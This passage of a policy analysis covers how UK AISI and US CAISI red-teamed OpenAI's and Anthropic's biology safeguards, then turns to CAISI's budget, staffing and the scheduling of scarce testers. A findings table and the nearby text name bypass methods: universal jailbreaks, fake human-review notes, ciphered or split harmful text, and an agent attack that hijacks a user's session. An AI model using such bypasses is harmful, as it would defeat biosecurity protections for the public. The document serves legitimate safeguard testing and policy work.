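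Developers that share a supplier also share its mistakes, such as any flaw in SecureBio's test of evading the checks on DNA orders.

### How the two institutes tested safeguards in 2025

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biology safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a team with expertise in both red-teaming and biosecurity looked for universal jailbreaks, and met OpenAI's staff about once a week. OpenAI gave the team:

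- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- versions of its models with certain guardrails removed
- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations
- the ability to test with some safeguards and account bans switched off

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, using models that ranged from unprotected to fully guarded. They could read about known weaknesses and the specific requests that Anthropic prohibits, and they could see the classifiers' scores. A tester who sees a score fall between attempts can tell that an attack is improving, even while the classifier still blocks it.

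| Tested by | What they found | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, on ChatGPT agent | Two software flaws that, combined with an attack on the AI agent itself, could give an attacker control of a user's session | OpenAI fixed them within one business day |
| UK AISI, on OpenAI's biology safeguards | Ways to get harmful content in or out without triggering moderation | OpenAI changed how it had configured the product |
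| UK AISI, on OpenAI's monitors | Universal jailbreaks | OpenAI improved the monitors and measured them against these jailbreaks |
| Both institutes, on Anthropic's classifiers | A false note that a person had reviewed the content could get it through | Anthropic patched the weakness |
| Both institutes, on Anthropic's classifiers | A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards |
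| Both institutes, on Anthropic's classifiers | Harmful text in cipher, or split into harmless-looking pieces | Anthropic improved its detection and filtering |

CAISI at first thought the two flaws it found in ChatGPT agent were useless to an attacker. Its cybersecurity and AI specialists had to combine their methods to turn the flaws into an attack, which worked about half the time.

The one-day repair is the only repair time either company gives, and it was for a security hole that endangered users. It doesn't show how quickly a developer can fix a classifier that lets through weapons questions. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on the biology safeguards, and some of the fixes required more training. By the end of the most intensive period, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only by using sophisticated techniques and triggering many warnings. With the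 usual bans switched on, OpenAI would probably have caught an attacker who did the same.

### Why continuing work may use experts better

Both companies concluded that ongoing testing finds more than a single test before launch. One likely reason is that testers don't have to relearn the system each time. Suppose a tester needs 30 hours to learn a developer's safeguards and ten hours to catch up with each new version. If the developer has four launches a year and brings in four new testers for each, those testers spend a total of 480 hours learning. If the same four testers stay all year, they spend 240 hours.

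Testers on a continuing project can also do some of their work in quiet months. This helps most when several developers release models at about the same time.

The evidence for these benefits is limited. Nobody compared continuing work with the same number of hours of separate tests, and both companies were describing a partnership they wanted to promote. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is also positive, but it attributes the benefits to in-depth access, which a developer could also grant for a single test. Testers who know a system well may stop noticing its weaknesses, so a developer should also bring in some new people.

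UK AISI has continued to get early access. A minister said in June that the institute was one of only a handful of organizations to have both Mythos and Fable before release, according to the House of Lords Hansard record *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What a larger CAISI would cost

The Institute for Progress, a think tank known as IFP, estimated in May 2026 what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It put the center's budget at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It then costed two larger versions:

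- A limited CAISI would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests on new American and foreign models, covering weapons and cyber risks, but would have to skip many secondary tasks.
- A fully equipped CAISI would cost $84 million. It could test more models more often, work with intelligence agencies and help set international standards.

Staff are the main expense. IFP assumes a technical employee earns $195,200, the top step of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, for a total of about $350,000 per person. Some senior researchers would need a higher salary than the scale allows.

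IFP's method also gives a rough idea of how many people each budget would pay for. It adds 10% to staff costs for other overheads, then another 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Removing these from $84 million leaves about $65 million for staff, or 185 people at $350,000 each. The same calculation gives about 57 people for the limited version and 33 for the $15 million budget. These totals include managers and support staff.

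Few of the 185 staff would be weapons experts, because IFP expects CAISI to develop its chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosives tests with agencies that have the expertise, such as the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy. Running more tests would therefore take more time from those agencies' specialists, who already have other work. If Congress enlarged CAISI without also adding specialists at those agencies, CAISI's engineers could still be waiting for the same few people.

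Contractors could fill part of the gap. The $84 million version includes about $7 million for contracts and grants. Even at $1,000 an hour, that would buy 7,000 expert hours, or more than 11 times the sample budget for one biology safeguard. CAISI would need the money for other specialists too, but it would probably run out of qualified people before it spent it all.

IFP points out that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of government spending to this work as Britain does. That comparison is a poor way to judge how much the United States needs to spend, because testing a model doesn't cost more in a country with a larger budget.

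### CAISI's position in December 2026

CAISI has received far less than $84 million. US fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026, but Congress does not appear to have settled the center's budget for that year.

| Proposal or decision | Amount for CAISI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 funding | Up to $10 million | Approved by Congress |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Request only |
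| House committee bill | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Advanced in June 2026; would permit the spending but not provide the money |
| Amendment to that bill | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |
| Senate spending bill for fiscal 2027 | No separate figure in the summary | Committee draft in November 2026 |

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said $20 million was not enough but acknowledged that nobody yet knew the right amount. He also offered but later withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Such a cap could keep the center short of experts even if it had the money to pay them.

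The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, still a draft bill on November 12, would give $1.1 billion to NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, but does not mention CAISI (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The loan that IFP counted covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so CAISI may now have $10 million instead of $15 million unless Congress or the administration finds more money. At $350,000 per person, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing.

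The center has also had trouble keeping its leaders. The government fired one director within days of hiring him in April 2026. His replacement, Chris Fall, left after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, July 2026). The head of NIST has since served as acting director. According to a report cited by Reuters (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026), the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House.

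By November, according to ABC News, the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Some critics fear that the White House could influence its findings, while others think closer ties could bring it more money. Staff turnover may be a more immediate problem for developers, because a tester who leaves takes away months of knowledge about the developers' safeguards.

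### Bringing in specialists during an emergency

A government that can't afford a large permanent staff could call in outside experts when it needs them. LawAI, a research organization that works on law and AI, studied how the US government might do this in a crisis and published six proposals in November 2025. It found that even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and a security clearance can take longer.

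LawAI considered three existing ways to bring experts into government the most promising, but each has a serious limitation. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act exchange program lets the government share the cost of an expert with their employer, but it excludes staff of for-profit companies. Agencies can appoint those staff as consultants, but consultants can't do work that regular employees already do. Schedule A, a special hiring authority, allows a wider range of work but has no way to share the cost.

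| Proposal | What it would add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List the experts already in government | A record of their skills and clearances | It adds no experts |
| Create a national reserve | Vetted outsiders who train together and can start quickly | It needs political support and money, and employers may want the same people in a crisis |
| Use standby contracts | Outside experts on retainer | New contracts take a long time to set up |
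| Widen hiring powers | Access to staff of AI companies | Their shares and future jobs can create conflicts of interest |
| Speed up clearances | Earlier access to classified work | People who aren't US citizens would still be excluded |
| Hire better recruiters | Faster recognition of qualified people | The government has to pay for them before any crisis |

LawAI thinks that none of these would be enough alone, with the possible exception of the reserve.

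The proposals mainly cover people who understand AI systems, such as attack testers and model evaluators. In a biological emergency, the government would also need virologists. The exchange program may suit virologists better than AI engineers, since many of them work at universities. It could also suit a nonprofit like SecureBio, but not a consultancy like Deloitte.

A reserve would help the government reach experts sooner without adding to their number. Suppose nine of the roughly 22 available people with experience of weapons or threat assessment join it. If an emergency involves a developer's model, the government would call them up just when that developer needs help to repair its safeguards. The reserve's rules would have to settle in advance whether members could continue helping the developer and who would pay them for it.

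### Ways to divide scarce testers

Outside emergencies, a testing institute still has to decide whom to help first. Suppose its experts have 60 hours a week between them. A small developer with a lower-risk model asks for 240 hours of testing. A week later, a large developer with a more dangerous model asks for 120. The table shows when each would get its results, counting from the first request.

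| Rule | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Order of request | Week 4 | Week 6 |
| Highest risk first | Week 6 | Week 3 |
| Half the hours reserved for each | Week 8 | Week 5 |
| Half reserved for each, with unused hours lent out | Week 6 | Week 5 |
| Highest payment first, if the large developer pays more | Week 6 | Week 3 |

Strict reservations waste time because half the experts have nothing to do before the large developer arrives and after its test ends. Lending out their unused hours gives the small developer its results two weeks sooner without delaying the large developer's.

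The rules also affect how developers behave and how far others can trust the results.

| Rule | Effect on small developers | Effect on independence | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of request | They have an equal chance if they can predict their release dates | Testers don't have to choose between clients | Booking early, including tests that may turn out to be unnecessary |
| Highest risk first | They usually wait unless their model is dangerous | It depends on who rates the risk | Overstating danger to get a place |
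| Reserved shares | They are protected if they have a share and may be shut out if they don't | Testers may grow too close to regular clients | Planning ahead, but also holding on to unused hours |
| Payment | Richer developers can outbid them | It is weakest when developers choose and pay their own testers | Asking only for tests worth the price, and drawing more experts into the work |

Testing the riskiest models first makes the most sense for public safety, but risk depends on a model's safeguards as well as its abilities. FAR.AI's tests showed that some developers' safeguards are much weaker than others', so a tester might reduce risk more by helping a developer with weak safeguards, even if its model is less capable. To save the experts' time, that developer should run automated attacks before they begin.

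Developers can more easily fund testing without compromising its independence if they pay into a common fund and the institute decides how to spend it. A developer that disliked a finding then couldn't punish the testers by taking its business elsewhere. Small developers could pay less. Large contributors might still threaten to leave the fund, so the arrangement would be safer if the law required them to pay.

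A mixed system is probably better than any single rule. An institute with 60 hours of expert time a week could reserve 30 for continuing work, 20 for the most urgent risks and 10 for small developers, and lend out any unused hours. It should publish these rules before developers start asking for exceptions.

### When developers hire from public institutes

Any rule for dividing testers works only if they stay. LawAI notes that higher pay and more flexible workplaces draw technical people away from the US government. It also doubts that the government could afford to employ hundreds of specialists at private-sector rates. A biologist who could charge $200 an hour as a consultant would match IFP's $195,200 salary in 976 hours, or about half a working year.

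Suppose a biologist at a public institute spends 30 hours a week testing safeguards, ten for each of three developers. If one developer hires her, it gets all 30 hours, but the pool of experts hasn't grown and the public has lost an independent reviewer. The pool grows only if the institute replaces her with someone from outside the field, who would need time to learn the job.

People also move from AI developers into government. Senior staff at the AI Security Institute previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its interim director came from the British intelligence agency GCHQ. A strict ban on moving to a developer might therefore keep good people from joining the institute. LawAI similarly warns that restrictions on later work may discourage experts from serving briefly in government.

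Longer notice periods would harm recruitment less and give an institute time to train a replacement. A developer that hires a public tester could pay for that training. Developers could also lend staff to an institute for a fixed period. These staff would be better suited to general research than to testing, because someone who owns shares in a developer shouldn't judge its models or those of its rivals.

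### A 12-month calendar

A developer can avoid some of this competition by booking experts long before it needs them. The calendar below is for a developer that expects a model to cross a capability threshold in biology on January 1, 2028. It uses the sample budget of 540 expert hours before launch. Four specialists with experience of weapons or threat assessment work 220 of those hours, and five general biologists work the other 320. The dates and hours are assumptions.

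| Months before | Date | Step | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | January 2027 | List the tasks that need classified information, look for a government sponsor and start recruiting nine experts | None |
| 10 | March 2027 | Sign contracts that reserve the experts' hours, and apply for two Top Secret clearances if the sponsor agrees | None |
| 8 | May 2027 | Train all nine experts for 20 hours each | 180, on top of the 540 |
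| 7 | June 2027 | Specialists describe how an attacker would proceed | 80 |
| 6 | July 2027 | Specialists settle the boundary cases in the classifier rules | 60 |
| 4 | September 2027 | Review the forecast, then have the general biologists check training examples | 200 |
| 3 | October 2027 | Grade test answers and begin red-teaming, with an outside institute if possible | 200 |
| 2 | November 2027 | Have the newly cleared specialists ask the government what the rules have missed | From the hours above |
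| 1 | December 2027 | Repair weaknesses and test again | Extra hours if needed |

A clearance application made on March 1 would take until October 30 at the current US average of 243 days. Many take longer, so the calendar includes two spare months. Hiring someone already cleared would be safer, but the developer would have to borrow a secure room either way.

A government agency would need to start at least as early. If hiring takes six months, an agency that begins in January 2027 will have its new expert in July, or later if a security clearance causes a delay. It also needs the money in its budget by then. The president's $27 million request for CAISI predates the release of Mythos Preview, which IFP describes as part of a marked jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

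The forecast may be wrong. Suppose experts charge $500 an hour, and a quarter of that for reserved hours the developer doesn't use. The next table compares the model reaching the threshold on the expected date with a decision at the four-month review in September that it won't.

| Cost | Model crosses on time | Developer cancels in September |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Training | $90,000 | $90,000 |
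| Paperwork for two clearances | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Work on the safeguard | $270,000 | $70,000 |
| Unused hours | None | $50,000 |
| **Total** | **$430,000** | **$280,000** |

The developer can use the attacker description, the rules and the trained experts for a later model, so not all of the $280,000 is wasted. Even if all of it were, early preparation could be worth the cost. If the forecast has a 50% chance of being right and preparation would save four weeks of delay, the developer breaks even when each week of delay costs $70,000. With a 10% chance, each week would have to cost $630,000. A large developer could easily lose more than that by postponing its best model, but a small one might not.

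The model could also cross the threshold early, for example on September 1, 2027. The developer would then still have 400 hours of work to do and would get no new clearances for two months, but its nine experts would be trained and under contract. Working ten hours a week each, they could finish in about four and a half weeks if the specialists helped the general biologists and no task delayed the others. The developer could block the whole subject until they finished.

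The table leaves out how reservations reduce the supply of specialists for everyone else. If three developers each reserve four specialists, they hold 12 of the roughly 22 who are available, possibly for models that never reach the threshold. They could tie up less of the supply by releasing the reserved hours as soon as a forecast changes, or by paying jointly for one group of six, to be used by the first developer whose model crosses the threshold. The joint group would leave six more specialists free for other work, but if two developers' models crossed in the same month, one developer would have to wait.
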